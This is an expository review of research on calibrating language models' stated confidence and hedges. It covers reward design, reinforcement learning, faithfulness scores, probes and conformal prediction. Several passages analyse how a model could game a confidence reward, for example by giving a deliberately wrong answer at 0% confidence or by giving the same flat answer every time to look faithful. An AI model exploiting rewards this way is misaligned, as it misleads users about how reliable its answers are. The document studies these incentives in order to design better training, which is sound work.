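The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%. Giving the first at 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and giving the second at 30% earns 0.09. Exaggerating confidence in the first to 100% reduces its expected reward to 0.20.

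The reward for correctness is essential. With squared error alone, the model could give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer at 60% would lose 0.24 on average. Log loss causes the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. The honest answer would then score 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. A larger reward would make this happen less often, but because log loss has no upper limit, the model would still score higher with a deliberate error whenever its honest answer was doubtful enough.

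Up to a factor of two, the squared-error reward of Damani and colleagues is equivalent to scoring a model's stated percentage across all the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. Multiplying the threshold scores by 1 − t makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one worth −t. If a model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q and declines at every threshold above it, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer is worth q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling these amounts gives exactly the squared-error reward.

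The table shows results for models trained on HotpotQA. The separate classifier is a second model of the same size that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
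| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. The models trained with it also wrote a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the analysis was not the main cause of the improvement in calibration. When the model rewarded only for correctness received the same instruction to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, and leaving the analysis out more than halved the length of its output.

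Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that is algebraically the same and got a similar result on factual questions. With training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers to which the model gave more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

A confidence estimate at the end of a response comes too late for the software around the model to look up a missing fact. Guo, Gu and colleagues therefore also trained a model to write "uncertain" in angle brackets whenever its reasoning reached a doubtful step. A right answer scored 5 points without this marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. If using the marker does not change the answer, it raises the expected score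 when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), or when p is below about 57%.

Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because the model ended only 59% of its responses with the required answer line before training, compared with almost 100% afterwards.

### When a model rarely states low confidence

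Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model writes. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models gave high confidences to wrong answers too. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. The model shifted between a few high values, which brought its confidence closer to its average accuracy.

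The cause lies in how the updates work. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes a particular confidence value, uᵢ the average reward for that value and J the average reward over all values. The update to that value's score inside the model is proportional to

πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Suppose a model facing a hard question states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 responses and 30% in one. Even if 30% is the right figure, the update towards it shrinks by a factor of 100. The update against 95% is also small, because J consists almost entirely of the reward for 95%, so the difference in brackets is close to zero.

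Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise, from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA, but they started from a pretrained model rather than a finished reasoning model. A third of their training questions also lacked both necessary paragraphs, which may have given the model clear cases where low confidence was appropriate.

Wang and colleagues add a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to widen the range of confidences. They sample 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and either 100% if the response is right or 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0% or 100%, they draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. For wrong answers, they train the model only on the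 confidence so it does not learn the faulty reasoning. Across 16 benchmarks, the added fine-tuning reduced calibration error and improved AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, also ran into a shortage of low confidences, but for a different reason. Cacioli wanted to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply a confidence that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if none of the ten was right to 95% if all were. Lin and colleagues had used similar labels, but for whole classes of arithmetic problems. Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers.

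That filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. After fine-tuning, AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and under the registered rules, the project was supposed to stop. Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with the same targets in random order gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the model must have learned something from the match between questions and targets. The result still needs replication, because the second attempt came after the first had failed and involved only one small model.

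The fine-tuned model stated either 5% or 95% confidence on almost every question. It was right on 22% of the answers it labelled 5% and on 77% of those it labelled 95%, so both labels were too extreme. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. It had fallen just as far with the filter in place, so the wrong answers in the training data can't fully explain the drop.

The targets count correct answers, so they require an answer key. Despite the paper's title, they do not measure self-consistency, which is how far a model's answers agree with each other. If the model makes the same mistake ten times, its target is 5%, whereas agreement would suggest near-certainty. Counting correct answers makes the targets better for training, but it also means that a user could not obtain the paper's ten-sample AUROC of 0.999 by sampling.

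### Where confidence sits inside the network

Gemma 3 4B's internal activations contained more information about its errors than the confidence it initially stated. Cacioli trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether its answers were right. A probe on a middle layer, at the last token of the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.837, and one on the last layer reached 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence on the same questions. Because the probes learned from graded answers, their success does not show that the model itself uses this information.

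Other work from 2026 suggests why this information fails to reach the output. According to Cacioli's summary, Kumaran and colleagues found that models compute a confidence level while writing the answer, store it at positions next to the answer and retrieve it when they state a number. Miao and Ungar found that activations encode how likely the answer is to be right and the confidence the model will state along perpendicular directions, so one can change without the other. Zhao and colleagues identified circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers.

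To see what their training changed, Guo, Gu and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into the confidence the model would have stated if processing had stopped there. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up with high confidence. After training, the late layers moved many wrong answers towards low confidence, while the network's representations changed little overall. They conclude that the training sharpened a signal the pretrained model already had. Teaching the model to mark doubtful steps changed the late layers much more, although a probe again found the strongest signs of a wrong answer in the middle layers.

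### Training on what readers conclude

A single percentage suits a question with one answer, but a biography or a clinical note contains many claims. Band and colleagues therefore define calibration by a reader's forecasts. The model writes a passage to answer an open-ended request, and the reader later uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. A doctor, for example, might have to choose a treatment after reading a note that gives condition A a 60% chance and mentions B and C as alternatives. The model is calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated.

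In the first stage of training, Llama 2 7B writes several passages on the same topic, and a stronger model merges them into one. If 90% of the passages name the band Alt-J as the answer and 5% name Blur, the merged text expresses those levels of confidence. Fine-tuning on such texts teaches Llama to state its confidence within a paragraph. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each passage with the logarithm of the probability a reader gives to the true answer. Two fine-tuned models simulate the reader. One lists the answers the passage suggests, and the other gives each a probability.

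Log loss is safe here because it depends on the probability given to the true answer rather than the model's confidence in the answer it chose. A passage that confidently dismissed a wrong answer would get little reward because it wouldn't bring the reader closer to the true one.

Band and colleagues also tested the passages on people, whom they told to ignore what they already knew. The readers' forecasts had a calibration error of 0.116, compared with 0.404 when the passages came from a model trained only to be accurate. Accuracy was about 60% in both cases. The comparison favours the new method, because the other model's passages contained no confidence statements and readers took them almost entirely at face value. Fine-tuning on the merged texts had already reduced the error to 0.163, so reinforcement learning contributed a much smaller part of the gain.

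Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also train a model on a listener's reaction, but their listener only accepts or rejects an answer. Mistral-7B wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model, acting as the listener, saw each response with the answer blanked out, so it had to judge by tone, detail and stated confidence. In the researchers' ranking, a right answer that the listener accepted tied for first with a wrong answer that it rejected. A right answer that it rejected came next, and a wrong answer that it accepted came last. Training on pairs of responses made the model more likely to produce the higher-ranked ones.

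In a test with five people and just under 80 questions, the number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers accepted hardly changed (31 and 30). With the simulated listener, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. The model also began to decline about a quarter of the questions, although none of its training examples did so. Some of its confident answers became rude, such as one that added "Duh" as the explanation after giving December, with 100% confidence, as the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

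Accepting or rejecting an answer conveys less information than a forecast. If the listener would accept an answer at either 70% or 95% confidence, the ranking doesn't favor the accurate figure, whereas the log reward does. The ranking also rates a rejected wrong answer no lower than an accepted right one, so it does little to train the model to find the right answer. However, the listener responds to tone and invented supporting detail, which can make an answer convincing even when it doesn't state its confidence explicitly. The passages in the experiment by Band and colleagues mostly used percentages and other fairly unambiguous phrases, so the experiment provides less evidence about how readers would interpret vaguer wording.

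### Transfer to new tasks

Band and colleagues trained their model only on trivia and then tested it on other material, with a language model as the reader. As in the earlier table for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give the highest average confidence the reader could have had.

| Test material | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error of the model trained only for accuracy | Highest possible average confidence |
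|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 64.7% | 0.108 | 0.367 | 76% |
| Jeopardy | 65.7% | 0.088 | 0.359 | 75% |
| School science | 56.9% | 0.213 | 0.439 | 78% |
| Biomedicine | 38.9% | 0.342 | 0.620 | 73% |
| Biographies | 46.8% | 0.266 | 0.601 | 73% |

The training helped on every kind of material, but the calibration error grew as accuracy fell. Accuracy was 26 points lower on biomedical questions than on trivia. If nearly all the calibration error on the biomedical questions was overconfidence, average confidence was at most a few points lower. The model seems to have learned a level of confidence that suited trivia and kept it on harder questions. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B after training with the reward for confidence. Its success rate dropped by 39.1% between an easier and a harder mathematics benchmark, while its average confidence dropped by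 only 9.7%.

The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones also carries over to other datasets, to varying degrees. The HotpotQA model of Damani and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the six other datasets. A version trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics but 0.60 elsewhere. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 written analyses of doubt raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.66, but accuracy outside mathematics fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

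Cacioli found a smaller effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the gain is hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model answered in a different format. The model with shuffled targets gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions, so it was a poor control.

After the listener training, an automatic judge rated 55% of Mistral-7B's answers on TruthfulQA truthful, up from 27%. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%, so the model was sometimes avoiding falsehoods by saying less.

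## Whether a model's hedges match its own uncertainty

The training methods described so far try to make a model's confidence match how often its answers are right. A hedge can also be compared with the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a model, asked the same question many times, gives one answer half the time and a contradictory answer the other half. If it states either answer without a hedge, the wording hides this disagreement, even when the answer is right. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) turned this idea into a score that can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

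### Decisiveness, confidence and faithfulness

Yona and colleagues break a response into assertions. For example, the response "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think he was born in ..." contains two assertions, and only the second is hedged. They then give each assertion two numbers between 0 and 1.

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the assertion, judging only by how the response words it. A flat statement scores close to 1, and "I'm almost sure" scores far higher than "I have no idea". For intrinsic confidence, the model answers the question 20 more times, and

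confidence = 1 − (number of answers that contradict the assertion / 20).

The faithfulness of the whole response is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average covers all assertions in the response.

Suppose a model names a film's screenwriter with a decisiveness of 0.95, and 8 of the 20 further answers name someone else. Confidence is 0.60, the gap is 0.35 and faithfulness is 0.65. A hedge that readers take to mean 60% would raise faithfulness to 1. One they take to mean 25% would bring it back to 0.65, because the score penalises too much hedging as heavily as too little. If the response also contains an assertion with a gap of only 0.05, the average gap falls to 0.20 and faithfulness rises to 0.80, so statements with small gaps can partly hide an overconfident one.

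The researchers used Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, to extract the assertions, rate their decisiveness and identify which answers contradicted each other. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on its judgments had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. To check the decisiveness ratings, the researchers inserted phrases such as "highly likely" into 100 answers. Gemini's average rating for each phrase generally agreed with a survey of how people read it.

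### Five models and four prompts

Yona and colleagues took questions from PopQA, a set about often obscure films, books and people, and from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They tried to keep only questions with a single right answer, and used 932 from each source. In one prompt, they asked only for a one-sentence answer. In another, they told the model to be less specific where it was unsure of the details. In a third, they told it to hedge if it was uncertain, and in a fourth they added four worked examples, half of them hedged.

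A plain average of faithfulness would favour models that are usually consistent. A model that never hedges would get a score equal to its average confidence, so one with an average confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8. The researchers therefore sorted the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, averaged faithfulness within each bin and then averaged the ten results. They called this measure conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

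| Model | PopQA, plain prompt | PopQA, asked to hedge | PopQA, hedging examples | Natural Questions, plain prompt | Natural Questions, asked to hedge | Natural Questions, hedging examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
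| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The models never hedged with the plain prompt, even though the most consistent one had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. With the instruction to be less specific, scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. Asking for hedges helped some models, but not reliably. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA with only the instruction to hedge and 0.53 when the prompt also included examples, while GPT-4 Turbo improved with the examples.

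When asked to hedge, the models also declined to answer about 10% of the questions, up from 1% with the plain prompt. The score excludes these questions, so a model gets no credit for declining exactly those questions on which its answers disagree.

One model, asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, answered flatly that it was Harold Pinter. When told to hedge, it answered that it was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. The hedge was an improvement, but Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how decisively models worded their answers and how confident they were in them, even in two of the best-scoring combinations of model and prompt. Models hedged some answers they gave consistently, and stated others flatly even when their repeated answers disagreed.

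Models' hedges may fail to match their uncertainty partly because of the text they learn from. Ulmer and colleagues write that people also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, and do so more often when speaking to a superior or discussing serious consequences. A model that imitates this would hedge according to the topic or tone of the conversation, whether or not its answers vary.

### What constant hedging would score

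Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG, the score a model gets if its decisiveness is independent of its confidence, whether it always answers decisively or varies its decisiveness at random. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) likewise gives 0.5 as the faithfulness score when decisiveness and confidence are unrelated.

The baseline is right for a model that is always decisive, but too low for most other strategies. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as cMFG assumes, and decisiveness is always d, the average gap is

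(d² + (1 − d)²) / 2.

This is 0.50 at d = 1 and 0.25 at d = 0.5. The same kind of calculation gives the other scores in the table.

| How the model hedges | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always fully decisive | 0.50 |
| Always at 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Always at 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Always at 0.5 | 0.75 |
| At a random level, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| At 0 or 1, chosen by coin toss | 0.50 |
| Exactly backwards (decisiveness = 1 − confidence) | 0.50 |
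| Exactly matching confidence | 1.00 |

Hedging that is unrelated to confidence can score from 0.50 to 0.75. A model that began every answer with a phrase readers take to mean "fifty-fifty" would score higher than every result Yona and colleagues reported, but it wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. Gemini Ultra's 0.70 could come largely from hedging more often. Their conclusion that the models hedge poorly still stands, and the results look worse against the higher baseline.

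The scores of 0.52 to 0.54 for models that never hedged probably result from the binning. Confidence estimated from 20 answers is always a multiple of 0.05. If each bin includes its upper edge, the bin from 0.1 to 0.2 holds the values 0.15 and 0.20, which average 0.175 instead of the bin's midpoint, 0.15. Across all ten bins, this raises the score of a model that never hedges to about 0.52.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a revised score, cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence the model shows. This avoids relying on bins with few answers, but it can give constant hedging an even higher score. If confidence runs evenly from 0.5 to 1, a model that always hedges at 0.75 has an average gap of 0.125 and scores 0.875. A better check is to shuffle a model's hedges at random among its answers and recalculate the score. If the score barely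 falls, the hedges contain little information about individual answers.

Both scores also reduce a phrase to one number, although readers interpret the same phrase differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents the confidence a phrase conveys as a probability distribution and uses that distribution to define a different measure of faithfulness.

### Prompting models to reflect on their certainty

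*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ten datasets on subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics. The main results cover 12 of the models. Without a request to hedge, each model's average cMFG was between 0.38 and 0.52. With the best simple prompt for each model and dataset, the averages were between 0.52 and 0.64, and GPT-5 had the highest. The highest of the 120 individual scores was 0.72, so constant hedging at one half would have scored higher than any of them.

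Some scores, such as Tulu3-8B's 0.14 on a set of science questions, are too low for all ten confidence bins to have contained answers. With no empty bins, even the worst possible hedging would score about 0.2, because an answer with confidence near 0.5 can't be off by much more than 0.5. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how the software handles empty bins.

MetaFaith is a method for writing better prompts. A strong model such as GPT-4o writes an instruction that describes the tested model as highly aware of its own certainty and gives examples of hedging language. Average scores were up to 0.24 higher with these instructions than with a simple request to hedge, and the models declined to answer only about 2% of questions, down from 7%.

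A preprint version of *MetaFaith* also tested prompts that included the hedging examples but not the description of self-awareness. The table gives the results on PopQA, shown as a range where prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored differently.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
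| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

None of these scores is above 0.75. The hedging examples alone account for between half and four-fifths of the improvement, as would be expected if the prompts mainly made the models hedge more. The hedges may also have become better matched to individual answers, but cMFG can't separate the two effects. People preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the wording was more helpful, but weaker evidence that it matched the model's confidence, because readers can't judge that from a single response.

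The preprint also gives reason to doubt the judge. Liu and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 answers and compared each scoring method's ratings with people's ratings of the same phrases. The 2024 method correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21, while their own reached 0.67. However, the seven judge models they list do not include Gemini Ultra, so the low figure may reflect a different model following the 2024 instructions.

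### Training models on their own disagreement

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, added hedges that match a model's own uncertainty to its training data. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, starts with ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. The confidence in each answer is the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. A fixed table converts this confidence into a phrase, from "impossible" for confidences up to 0.1 to "certain" for those above 0.9. For example, if eight of the nine do not contradict an answer, its confidence is 0.89 and the phrase is "very likely". The researchers add the phrase to the answer and fine-tune the model on the results, without needing to know which answers are right.

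In one version, a second model works the hedge into the sentence. In the other, a template adds a statement such as "It is very likely" at the end. GPT-5 judged the results on PopQA.

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to hedge | Fine-tuned, hedge within the sentence | Fine-tuned, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
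| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Only two of the six fine-tuned models beat constant hedging, and by no more than 0.04. But Eikema and colleagues also report how often each phrase appeared, so we can estimate how the same hedges would score if they were shuffled among the answers. With hedges inside the sentence, OLMo 2 13B called 34% of its answers "impossible", 20% "almost impossible" and 16% "somewhat doubtful", and used six other phrases for the rest. If we take each phrase to mean the middle of its range, assigning this mix at random would score about 0.63. The model scored 0.78, so its hedges followed its confidence. The version with hedges at the end scored 0.73, also against an estimate of 0.63, so its hedges were informative too, even though a constant hedge would have scored higher.

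The improvement carried over to questions from other datasets. With hedges inside the sentence, the same model scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a phrase did slightly better on all three datasets, scoring 0.78 to 0.81. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the plain prompt. The loss was larger compared with asking the model to hedge. On Natural Questions, asking raised accuracy from 44.7% to 48.0%, while fine-tuning lowered it to about 41%.

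A hedge that matches the model's uncertainty can still make for a strange answer. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the fine-tuned model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley, giving the user a name and nearly denying it at the same time. The model called more than half of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". These hedges reflected the many different names it gave when asked repeatedly, not any particular evidence against the people it named. "I'm only guessing" would describe this better than "impossible", and declining to answer might be better still.

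The easiest way for a model to become faithful is to give the same answer every time and state it flatly. Its wording would then match its confidence, even if the answer was wrong. Eikema and colleagues checked for this by comparing 20 answers per question before and after training. The mix of answers differed only slightly more between the original and trained models than between two sets of samples from the original model.

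*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write a numerical confidence after each sentence. The model gets a higher reward when that number is close to the level of agreement among its samples. Further rewards for correct answers and for calibration against the truth discourage it from settling on one wrong answer.

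The model also predicts what share of its confidences will be faithful. If the actual share is F and the prediction is P, the quality of this self-assessment is

Z = 1 − (P − F)².

For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. If three of four confidences are faithful and the model predicted that only one would be, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. A correct prediction would raise the multiplier to 2. Another model then replaces the numerical confidences with suitable hedges, so developers can change the style without repeating the training.

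Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, and gains on ten tasks after training on a single dataset. When people compared how natural, varied and helpful the hedges were, they preferred this method to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average. These comparisons measure the quality of the writing more than how well it matches the model's confidence, and a percentage improvement does not show whether the hedges do better than repeating the same hedge every time.

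They also write that reflective prompts like MetaFaith's reduce accuracy, although the MetaFaith paper reported that accuracy was largely preserved. Both can be true, because the MetaFaith paper compared its prompts with a simple request to hedge, which had already reduced accuracy by making models decline more questions.

### Faithful but wrong

Faithfulness does not depend on whether an answer is true. Yona and colleagues imagine a model trained on conspiracy theories that consistently repeats a falsehood. If it states the falsehood without hedging, its faithfulness is 1. To be calibrated, it might have to hedge, which would suggest uncertainty that its answers do not show.

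Faithfulness and calibration can conflict. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to each of 100 questions and gets 60 of them right. If it gives every answer without a hedge, its faithfulness is 1 and its calibration error is 0.40. If it gives every answer with a stated confidence of 60%, its calibration error drops to 0, but its faithfulness drops to 0.60.

Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness partly because faithful hedges require only information about the model's own answers, while calibration requires more. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones can be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which doesn't help anyone choose between them.

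Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulate a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer some questions, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%. They suggest that models should hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them, and that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They call the confident errors that remain "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

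This definition makes a hedge easier to test, but most users want to know whether the answer is right, which is a different matter. A hedge that perfectly matches the agreement among a model's sampled answers can separate right from wrong answers only as well as that agreement does. If the samples agree more often than they are right, the hedge will be overconfident too.

Most models can also vary their hedges and still be calibrated, because they have some ability to recognise their errors. Yona, Geva and Matias themselves put AUROC at 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions.

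### Whether agreement measures belief

The case for faithfulness also depends on how well agreement between samples reflects the model's own certainty. Yona and colleagues count contradictions because a stricter test would treat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as different answers. But counting contradictions can overstate confidence. If a model names Honolulu once and then answers "Hawaii" 20 times, none of the 20 answers contradicts Honolulu, so the model's measured confidence in the city is 1 even though it never named it again.

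Liu and colleagues instead count a response as half a contradiction if it neither supports nor contradicts the assertion. If their judge put "Hawaii" in this category, confidence in Honolulu would be 0.5. They also report collecting the 20 responses with beam search, which looks for the highest-scoring distinct strings instead of drawing answers at random. A model that answers "Paris" in 95 of 100 random draws could have several wrong cities on such a list, so agreement within the list is a poor estimate of how often the model gives each answer.

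A model's faithfulness score can depend heavily on how researchers measure its confidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that some methods for improving calibration harm faithfulness, because GPT-5-mini's score on PopQA fell from 0.51 to 0.14 with a method called SAR. But SAR lowered the confidence estimates without changing how decisive the text was. In early tests, the researchers had also rejected other confidence measures because those measures matched decisiveness poorly, and this selection favours a measure that makes the models look more faithful.

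Models may also have information about their errors that agreement between sampled answers doesn't capture, as Wang and Zhang's results on common misconceptions and Cacioli's probes suggest. If a model repeats a misconception while its internal activations indicate that the answer is doubtful, stating it without a hedge would be faithful by the sampling measure but unfaithful by the internal one. Agreement is therefore best understood as a prediction of the model's next answer, which a user can check by asking again.

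### Asking public chatbots the same question every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did this on a larger scale in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then assessed by hand the repeated responses to 22 questions, including some on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The criteria included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and whether it gave materially the same answer over time.

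Many answers were accurate, and only a handful of cases were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. These cases matter because someone who asks only once cannot see that the answer changes. But they do not directly measure a model's intrinsic confidence. Over ten weeks, companies can update their models and web sources can change, so a different answer may be a correction.

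Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and several models describing rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot repeated such an answer consistently and without hedging, its faithfulness would be close to 1. Adding "probably" would not fix the answer, because the user needs the date of the information or the name of the nation where the rule applies.

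## How conformal factuality guarantees an answer

A hedged answer leaves readers to decide which claims to rely on. With conformal factuality, the developer chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and software deletes doubtful claims so that on average at most 10% of answers still contain a false one. A mathematical proof guarantees this limit for any language model, even one that judges its own answers poorly. The proof comes from conformal prediction, which is easier to understand on a simpler task than writing text.

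### Split conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method with a program that names the object in a photograph. The program gives every possible label a probability, but these probabilities may be badly calibrated. The developer therefore sets aside a calibration set of, for example, 500 photos that people have labelled and the program was not trained on. Each photo's score is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the right label, so a high score means the program was badly wrong.

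The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks one as the threshold. With n photos and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 photos and a 10% error rate, 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so k is 451. Given a new photo, the program lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the 451st score is 0.80, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. A photo for which the program gives "fox squirrel" 0.55, "grey squirrel" 0.25 and everything else less than 0.20 gets a list of two labels. The list contains the right label with a probability of at least 90%.

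This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the old photos and the new one could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. The new photo's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 451st old score is 451/501, or just over 90%. The 450th score would give only 89.8%, which is why the formula uses n + 1 instead of n. Photos drawn at random from one fixed source are exchangeable, but photos from two different cameras may not be.

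This argument doesn't depend on how good the program is. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. A bad program makes the lists less useful, but they remain valid. If its scores were random noise, the list would still contain the right label 90% of the time, because it would include about 90% of all labels.

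The 90% is an average over both new photos and possible calibration sets, so a particular calibration set can produce a threshold that is too strict or too lenient. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples. For a 90% target, the actual rate is then typically between 88% and 92%.

### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

A program can't score every possible text the way it can score a thousand labels, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrated the sampling process in *Conformal Language Modeling*. The model writes answers one at a time, and the software adds each one to a set unless the model gave it too low a probability or it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Sampling stops when a measure of confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after 20 answers.

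If each answer had a known, independent chance of being acceptable, the stopping point would be easy to calculate. If that chance were 40%, the probability that k answers all fail would be 0.6 to the power of k. This is 13% for four answers and 8% for five, so five would be enough for a 10% error rate. But the chance is unknown and differs from question to question, so the researchers use past examples to set the thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping.

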